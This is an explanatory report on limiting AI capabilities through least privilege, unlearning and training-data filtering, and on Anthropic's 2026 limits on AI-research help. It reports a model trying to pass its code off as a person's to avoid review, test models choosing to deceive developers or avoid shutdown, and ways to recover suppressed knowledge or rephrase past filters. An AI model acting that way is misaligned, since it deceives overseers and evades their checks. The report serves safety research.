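This theorem rules out a perfect version of least privilege for many ordinary uses of machine learning. It is about what someone can infer from data, so it doesn't prove that a model can't lose its knowledge of chemistry. The extra fact someone can infer may also be harmless, and the limit can disappear when the input completely determines the answer.

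Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to deny access by default and list what to permit, because anyone who lists prohibitions will forget some. The chemistry experiment did the reverse, removing one subject and leaving the model everything that nobody had thought to test. Starting at the lowest rank and raising it when necessary is closer to their advice. But the first hundred factor pairs don't correspond to any particular subject, so a developer can't use the rank to permit bridge design and nothing else.

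### Somebody has to set the level

The 2026 design keeps the complete model, so a thief who copies it gets every ability, and an employee who controls the setting can raise it. Rauba and colleagues also warn that people may recover suppressed abilities through clever prompts or further training, and that a company or government could use the same controls for censorship.

Operating systems have this weakness too. Each has a supervisor program that can change everybody's permissions, and if that program fails, the protection fails too. Engineers try to keep such programs small and simple enough to inspect line by line. An allocator that judges whether a stranger's question about viruses is legitimate can't be nearly as simple. In the experiments, the allocator had only the prompt and the model's own uncertainty, with no information about the user. A person who writes the prompt can influence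 both, much as Tymshare's user chose the name of the file.

People are also bad at limiting permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Another analysis found that users and programs in cloud computing accounts used only 1% of their permissions. A company that sells access to an AI has an additional reason to give the model more ability than it needs, because customers notice poor answers but rarely notice excess ability.

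### Limiting each request and limiting what exists

The minimality principle is stricter than least privilege because it limits which abilities developers create at all. Yudkowsky thinks the danger could begin during training, before anybody has sent a request. An allocator would not stop a model that gained harmful goals and a way to act on them then. The developer's own staff would probably also use the model at full capability, perhaps to write the software that enforces the limits.

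Computer security has had a similar dispute. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called least privilege "fundamentally wrong" because it reduces the damage from some security holes but almost never removes them. His example was a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses. Engineers had prevented it from reading the disk, but an attacker who took it over could still supply false addresses and steal the user's connections, because supplying addresses was its job.

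The same problem is severe for a pivotal act. Access limits could keep the AI away from the internet and the laboratory's payroll, but the technology it was asked to design might itself kill people.

Bernstein preferred to write fewer bugs, write less code, and arrange programs so that most of the code couldn't violate the user's security even if it was faulty. In 1998, his mail program, qmail, had about half as much code as its main rival, Sendmail. Ten years after qmail's release, nobody had claimed his reward for finding a security hole. Writing less code resembles minimality, because leaving out a feature prevents its misuse.

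### What the rule offers an AI developer

A practical advantage of least privilege over minimality is that a developer can build a general model, sell it to everyone, and still limit most of its uses, so the developer doesn't have to fall behind competitors to be safer. Developers can also limit a model's tools and data now, without understanding the network, for example by giving an agent that knows about banking no means of sending money.

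The rule also protects against mistakes that nobody has predicted, as the OpenSSH case shows. An AI developer similarly doesn't know which of its model's abilities will cause trouble. Requiring a reason for each permission is useful even if some of the reasons turn out to be wrong.

Networks can also be made more like a set of files, with separate parts for separate subjects. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Text about viruses always trained the virology module but only sometimes trained the parts shared by all subjects. Switching a module off then made the model roughly as weak in that subject as a model never trained on it. After a single training run, developers can switch the four modules on or off in any of 16 combinations.

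The separation improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that the improvement continues at the size of the leading models or that the separation lasts through later stages of training. Overlapping subjects are also a problem, since making vaccines and making biological weapons require some of the same knowledge.

A developer could delete a module before releasing the model, so that users and thieves never have a copy with the module's ability. The developer would still have had the complete model for a time. To avoid that too, it would have to leave the dangerous material out of the training data.

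## Training a model without chosen knowledge: data filtering experiments

Developers have filtered training data for years, mostly to keep out pornography, abuse and private information. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether filtering can also prevent a model from learning a whole dangerous subject. Filtering is inconvenient because a developer who does it badly has to retrain the model from scratch. Training on everything and removing the dangerous knowledge afterwards would be much easier.

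### Making a model forget

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model that has already been trained. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model a little further. This training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, and keeps the activity as it was on other text. Afterwards the model does badly in exams on the subject.

The knowledge is usually still there, though. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then tested them on others. The retraining gave away none of the test answers, so a model that did well must have kept them. The measure was:

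recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the original training, the rate was above 88%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the unlearned one scored at least about 62%. The methods had mostly hidden the information without removing it.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that tend to recover forgotten material after further training on harmless text that doesn't contain it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar recovery with newer methods, after an attack on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and a variant of it regained 30. The versions that regained little had either hardly changed during unlearning or lost much of their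 general ability. A method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces this recovery but doesn't eliminate it.

### How filtering works

A filtering experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers define the unwanted subject and decide where it ends. They might want to remove medicine but keep biology. They often choose a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject, so that they can publish their results.
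2. They label the text. A training set can have hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so a small, cheap program called a classifier does most of the work. It learns from examples that experts or a larger AI have labelled.
3. They delete the labelled documents, or remove only the relevant words. They usually add other text to make up the amount.
4. They train one model from scratch on the filtered data and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. Any difference between the two should then come from the filtering.
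5. They test both models on the unwanted subject, on neighbouring subjects and on unrelated ones. Some researchers then try to teach the filtered model what it missed, to see how long its ignorance lasts.

### Leaving out biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that last question most thoroughly, in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and they measured that knowledge with a public multiple-choice exam whose questions are fairly harmless.

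A shorter account of the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, says that the filter searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 specialised terms. The simplest version removed any document containing two or more of the terms, which eliminated 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a classifier rechecked flagged documents during the final stage and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

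O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the exam, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model can't compare the choices. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

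The researchers then simulated an attacker who has a copy of the model by training it for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers they had filtered out. The filtered models learned from this but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Models with a rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the subject, soon returned to the unfiltered level, and even further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to bring them back to it.

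EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, calls this resistance and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The protection depends mostly on what data an attacker can find, because the computing power for an attack is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one of these training runs at about $50 and estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100. Collecting the data is harder. The exam and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

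### Leaving out weapons at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They built six classifiers and tested them on documents an AI had written for the purpose. The best was a large model given written instructions about what to flag, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they chose a much smaller model trained on labelled examples that was nearly as accurate.

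Filtering lowered accuracy on a weapons-related exam from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing alone gives 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filtered model kept about 67% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Its scores on prose, code, mathematics and harmless science did not fall significantly.

This is much weaker evidence than O'Brien and colleagues provided. The unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that removing a third of that knowledge was a small effect. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back. Their most useful finding may be that having the large model double-check the small one's labels produced a filter that slightly raised the weapons score, even though the large model had done best on the artificial documents.

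### Removing medicine word by word

Both of those studies removed whole documents. If a town history has one paragraph about an epidemic, deleting the document loses the rest of the history, but keeping it leaves that paragraph in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge without damaging knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small aren't good enough at anything dangerous to measure a loss.

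The researchers labeled tokens with a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into concepts that people can name. About 600 of the concepts were medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule was meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". The researchers then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and used it to label the entire training set.

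Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the marks. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces each medical token with a blank so the model never sees it.

#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

For each filtered model, Rathi and Radford worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

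slowdown = computing power used for the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same error on medical text

For the largest models, token removal slowed training by a factor of more than 7,000, and whole-document filtering by a factor of about 30. Suppose a filtered model takes 7,000 hours to train. An unfiltered model on the same computer would be just as good at medical text after about one hour if the filtering was token removal, or about 233 hours if it was document filtering.

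The 7,000-fold figure compares training compute, not medical skill. Training compute normally grows with roughly the square of a model's size, so the largest filtered model was as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the figure presumably depends on extrapolating beyond the measurements.

Other tests gave similar results. On two medical entrance and licensing exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering made the models' free-form answers to health questions 10 to 20 times less correct, and one model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but did not lower scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

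The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the model's medical skill. To do that by further training the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering over circuit breaking. The two studies differed in subject, model size and the method they compared filtering with, so the advantage of document filtering may vary a lot from case to case.

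#### Responding properly to a missing subject

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge might be harder to control, because it might not recognise the questions it should learn to refuse. Earlier work gave some reason for this worry, since models that had seen less abusive text were worse at recognising abuse.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

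Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. The model is much worse at distinguishing topics within the missing subject, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach it to decline all medical questions, but probably not to decline only some kinds.

### Ways for the knowledge to come back

#### Through the prompt

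A model can use a fact given in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a research summary that contained the answer. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with them they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool could find such summaries itself.

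Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

There are decent replies when the danger is a person misusing the model. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. A company that runs the model on its own computers can give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers, a limit that applies when the model is used. Rathi and Radford add that a model has to reason at length about a subject it doesn't know, and if it reasons in writing, monitors have more chances to notice.

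These replies are weaker when the danger is the AI itself. An AI with harmful goals and an internet connection could look up what its developers left out, and would probably make better use of it than most people. Developers would then have to combine filtering with strict limits on what the AI can read.

#### Through mistakes in the labels

Every filter has to trade off missing hazardous documents against removing harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In a very large training set, the 2% of hazardous documents it missed may be a lot of text.

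Even a small amount of text that gets past a filter can teach a model some of what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. In their own experiments, a slightly less accurate classifier made filtering considerably less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by having it remove far more text, but this made models somewhat worse at every other subject, though larger models were affected less.

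Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of labelling errors. As in the modular models of Roland and colleagues, clearly labelled text on the unwanted subject trains only a reserved part of the network, which the developers later delete. Unlabelled text on the subject also tends to train the reserved part, so it does less harm than it would in an ordinary filtered model. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, it removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but training took about 6% more computing power. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU.

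#### Through reasoning

A model can learn some of a removed subject from the data that remains. The best measurements of this come from models that read proteins or DNA, where researchers can define the missing subject exactly. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved with size even on viral proteins, which they had not been trained on. Their improvement there was about 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement (with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on other proteins. The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made predictions worse.

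The genome model Evo 2 was trained on data that excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that a simple program could still use the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as it could with an unfiltered model. Further training on some species improved Evo 2's handling of close relatives in less than an hour on one chip, but helped much less with more distant relatives.

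So a model can work out part of a missing subject when the subject follows the same rules as one it has learned, but it can't deduce what happened in a particular laboratory in 1987. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts that appear in few documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up anywhere. An AI that could carry out a pivotal act would have to be extremely good at deduction, and might rediscover much of what its developers had left out.

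#### In larger models

The language models in these three studies were far smaller than the leading ones. As of late 2026, the evidence on how filtering works at larger sizes is encouraging but limited. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more of the unwanted skill from larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models. Undoing the filter also cost more for larger protein models, but only about $80 even for the largest.

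The trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful in its prompt. Testing this is expensive. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in one recent study took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, or roughly $80,000 at $4 an hour, and a training run for a leading model would cost vastly more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cost, errors and slow results among the main obstacles to this kind of research.

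### Taking one subject out, or putting only the necessary ones in

A filtered model is still a general system. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of the training documents, and their model could still discuss law, cooking, programming and human nature. Under the minimality principle, developers would instead start with nothing and add only the subjects the task needs, much as Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny access by default.

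Filtering adds little to the cost of training and removes little that customers want, at least for a subject like biological weapons. Most leading laboratories already do some filtering, but it is usually modest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from November 2026, mentions filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs.

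Starting with no data and adding only what the task requires would reduce performance much more than filtering out chosen topics. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a well-established link between the size and variety of a model's training data and its performance. A model trained only on chemistry texts might reason badly even about chemistry, because its training data would leave out most written examples of reasoning. Hubinger's STEM AI is the closest proposal to this approach, and nobody has built one at the scale of the leading models.

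*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters whose developers chose what to put in, training it only on text written before 1931. They didn't need a list of later inventions to remove, because the cut-off date excluded all of them, including any they might have forgotten. Such a model should know nothing about electronic computers. But the developers chose the text by date and not by task, and the novels and newspapers of the time contain a great deal about how people think.

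### Filtering out people, AI and machine learning

Biological weapons weren't what Yudkowsky most wanted to keep away from a first AGI. He was more worried about human psychology and AI programming.

The closest test so far is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about AI that misbehaves, so they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text that discusses AI systems or depicts sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two options, one of which involved something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

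The unfiltered model chose the bad option 45% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another. Filtering reduced these rates to 31% and 22% and barely affected general ability. Tice and colleagues reduced them further, to 9% and 6%, by keeping all the original data and adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

The model with more knowledge about AI behaved better than the one with less, which counts somewhat against minimality. But the experiment measured what models tend to choose, and Yudkowsky was at least as worried about what an AI would be able to do. The filtered model also kept basic knowledge about AI. Tice and colleagues accept that filtering may still be worthwhile for some material, such as details of how people monitor a model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out research papers that describe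 effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. But a model without this knowledge would be less useful for safety research, which has to discuss these things.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filtered human psychology out of training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes a small step in that direction: training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and comparing how well they understand other minds. A full filter would be far harder to design than one for virology, because people write about people all the time, in novels, emails, court judgments and restaurant reviews, and even technical text gives clues about them. Removing all of it might leave little besides tables and equations.

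Nobody seems to have published a test of filtering out machine learning either. It would be easier to define than psychology, since much of it is in research papers, textbooks and code with recognisable terms. As with STEM AI, the problem is the overlap with statistics and optimisation. Removing medicine made a model slightly worse at biology, and removing machine learning would probably do more damage to its statistics and optimisation. A model that kept those subjects might also be able to reinvent much of what the filter removed.

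## Whether an AI that does frontier science can be kept from improving AI

Even a perfect filter for machine learning would leave a scientific AI with most of the skills that AI research requires. Like many chemists and biologists, AI researchers write programs, solve equations, run experiments and adjust settings to improve a result. This is a problem for minimality because the usual pivotal act requires an AI extremely good at engineering, while Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stay away from AI programming.

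### Shared skills

The overlap is easiest to see in optimisation. A chemist looking for the most stable shape of a molecule can start with a guess, then repeatedly move each atom a little in whichever direction lowers the energy. Developers train a neural network in much the same way, except that they adjust its weights to lower its error. One formula describes both:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of numbers to adjust (atom positions or weights), L is the quantity to reduce (energy or error), ∇L points in the direction where L rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. If someone finds a better way to choose η for molecules, AI developers could also try it when training models.

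Programming skills carry over too. Weather simulations and language model training both require code that keeps large numbers of chips from sitting idle while they wait for one another. An AI that got good at writing such code for weather simulations could probably write it for language models. Both fields also need controlled experiments, and researchers who notice when a result is too good to be true.

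Much scientific work now includes building AI. At the launch of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described a genomics project that Mythos 5 had carried out over more than a week, largely by itself. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine learning model to find cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. The trained model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. Mythos 5 could not have completed the project under a ban on designing neural networks.

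Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a virology test in which a similar machine learning skill, knowing when not to trust training data, improved the model's score. Claude models had to predict whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy could still assemble their outer shells. In some versions of the test, they could train a program on public data from a different type of the virus. Several earlier Claude models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about equally well either way.

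### Better chips, materials and algorithms

An AI can also speed up AI development without working on it, which was one of Hubinger's worries about STEM AI. Progress depends on a laboratory's "effective compute", which is its physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently its methods use that power. Suppose a scientific AI discovers a material that doubles the computing power that a given sum buys, and a mathematical shortcut that removes a fifth of the arithmetic needed to train a model. The shortcut lets the same chips do 1.25 times as much training, so the two discoveries together multiply effective compute by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. A laboratory with $1 billion could then train a model that would previously have cost $2.5 billion.

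Both factors are already growing fast. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 8 months. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7).

These routes work at different speeds. A new chip material might take years to reach a factory, but a laboratory can use a better algorithm in its next training run. A minimal AI only has to stay safe until it finishes its task, so a developer might reasonably worry only about the fast routes.

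### Five places for a barrier

Suppose a developer wants an AI to discover better battery materials without helping anyone to build better AI. It could put a barrier in at least five places:

- The developer could limit the AI's knowledge by leaving machine learning out of the training data. The AI would then lack the many practical tricks that laboratories have found by trial and error, though it might reinvent the basics or look them up.
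- It could limit the AI's skill, for instance by keeping it bad at long programming projects. That would make reinvention harder, but battery researchers also need someone to write their simulations, so the science would suffer.
- It could limit the AI's willingness by training it to decline AI research. This would cost the science little, but like any trained refusal it would leave the ability in place. The AI would also have to recognise that a question about faster arithmetic might end up serving a training run. An AI with harmful goals might decline to help people improve AI and still try to improve itself.
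- It could limit permission, with rules and filters that determine who may ask for what. The developer can change these in a day and make exceptions for safety researchers. They do nothing about people who are exempt, or about requests that the filter fails to recognise.
- It could limit access to computing power, giving the AI too few chips to train a large model. Nobody would have to judge what a request was really about, and the AI could not secretly train a powerful successor on those chips. But it could still test ideas on small models, and people with more chips could use the ones that worked.

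Limiting computing power may separate science from AI research better than the other four barriers, at least where the science needs only small models, as the genomics project did. It would work less well for science that needs enormous simulations. None of the five would stop a chip company from using the new battery material in a better chip.

### What Anthropic limited in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic put a barrier of this kind around a leading model on 9 June 2026. It released the model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, and to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

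The launch post listed safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The safeguard on AI research appeared only in the 319-page system card. It covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The card's examples were building the systems that prepare and run a model's main training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

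In the first version, which Willison (2026) quotes, the limit was secret. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding a pattern to the network's internal activity, or attaching a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

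AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Under the new policy, which Anthropic described in an 11 June revision of the system card, classifiers look for requests on the restricted topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. When the request comes from a developer's own software connected to Fable 5, the system blocks it by default and gives a reason.

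The limit itself stayed in place. Keeping it secret had made it harder to evade, since people who don't know about a filter have no reason to rephrase their questions. But the secrecy also meant that a researcher who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the idea was poor or Anthropic had weakened the reply.

#### What users lost

The limit on AI research did not affect most users. They lost considerably more help with biology and chemistry, because Fable 5 at launch passed most requests in those subjects to Opus 4.8. The three safeguards described in the launch post affected just under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. So the public version of a model that was very good at science was more restricted in biology than in AI research.

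Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. The system card offers limited support for this, because it says the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But many of these researchers would have run into the biology safeguard anyway. Anthropic also warned that its classifiers might make more mistakes while it refined them.

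Opus 4.8, the model that took over, was also good at AI research tasks. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Opus 4.8 made the program 33 times as fast on average, and Mythos 5 made it 70 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is, so nobody should expect them in a real training run. A rival whose requests went to Opus 4.8 would have been slower than one with full access to Mythos 5, but still much faster than one with no AI.

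### The case for slowing self-improvement

The reason Anthropic gave in the system card was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though the company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also had other reasons. Its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson mentioned national security. The company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to get more out of their own chips. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

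Lermen makes a more general case for concern about AI that does AI research, which applies to every laboratory. If an AI's research ability is C, and the ability improves in proportion to itself, then:

dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

This is exponential growth, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. The model assumes that slow experiments, scarce data and a shortage of chips don't limit this growth, though they may well. Still, if Lermen is right, people might have very little time to study systems at about human level before much stronger ones replaced them.

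They would also struggle to keep track of the research. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Other AI systems would have to summarise the rest, and people would have to trust the summaries.

Lermen's third concern is that AI will speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment. Developers can automatically measure how fast a program runs or how many exam questions a model gets right, and train an AI to do better on either. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would deceive its developers if it had the chance.

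### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what would be safe. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he proposed that a laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power over the others. Anthropic was instead using its top model for its own frontier research and hindering outsiders who tried to do the same. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would prefer to open it up to everyone, but he argued that a company that does want to slow it should restrict itself first.

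Anthropic's documents support the factual part of this. According to the system card, Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their day-to-day research and engineering before release. One interpretability researcher, for example, had Claude build tools for steering a model's behaviour and then run the experiment. Howard called the treatment of outsiders "sabotage", which fairly describes the secret version of the limit but not the visible one.

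Howard's rule alone would not stop progress at the frontier for long. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and keeps its best model away from AI research, while a rival uses that model to catch up in four months. The rival then has a model as good as the leader's and can keep advancing, unless it accepts the rule too. Anthropic's limit has the opposite weakness, because it slows the followers but not the leader.

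Yudkowsky considers both the leader and its followers dangerous. Anthropic would support a slowdown that all the leading developers could verify, but it thinks a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, though it also gives every leader a reason to continue.

### Limiting customers does not limit the system

Minimality concerns what an AI can do, and Anthropic's policy didn't change that. Like the least-privilege designs, the policy left the complete model in existence, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic's staff could still use the model's full ability to do AI research, and so could a state that stole the weights, a risk Anthropic acknowledges in the system card.

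Restricting customers helps against a careless rival, but an AI with harmful goals is most dangerous when left unrestricted in the developer's own laboratory, where it works on the software that will train and test its successors. Anthropic reviewed 886 internal uses of a nearly finished version of Claude and found some worrying behaviour, including one case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic had seen no sign of unexpected coherent goals during training, and it judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low.

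A limit on customers could still be useful in a plan like MIRI's from 2017, which needed a leading project with time to spare. The limit might slow the leader's rivals and give the leader months for safety work. But the leader would have to use those months for safety, and competitors may expect it to use them to build a better model.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

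The overall pace of progress rose by much less. The system card, published the same month, says that AI was well short of doubling it, and that most of the gain was in carrying out engineering work, with less in research judgement. The two figures are compatible. If engineering had been half of the work and became eight times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 1/2 + 1/16 of the original time and so be about 1.8 times as fast.

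AI does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had already closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer well to full-size models.

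Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April, beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

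Later reports suggest heavier use. In November, Anthropic told investors that Mythos had got Claude running on a new brand of chip, AMD's, in three days with almost no human help. Similar work had previously taken dozens of engineers months. According to a chart that Willison describes, OpenAI's median researcher used almost no AI coding help in February and about $600 worth a day in late August.

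#### Authors grade the AI's attempt at their own question

Most tests of AI research have a fixed score, which makes them easy to mark but leaves out the choice of what to study. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed "shadow evaluations" to include that choice. They gave an AI agent the main question of a good unpublished paper, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's result as they would a submission to a leading conference.

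They did this with two papers, one about the personalities that language models take on and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8, the model that replaced Fable 5 for flagged requests, and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and their first ideas were similar to the authors'. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a different approach.

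The reviewers could have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers is a very small sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one of the experiments, so the weakness wasn't unique to Claude. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which might not fail.

How much this weakness slows AI development depends on how much of the work needs judgement. Anthropic argues that major new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of this kind of work.

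### Whether strength in science can come alone

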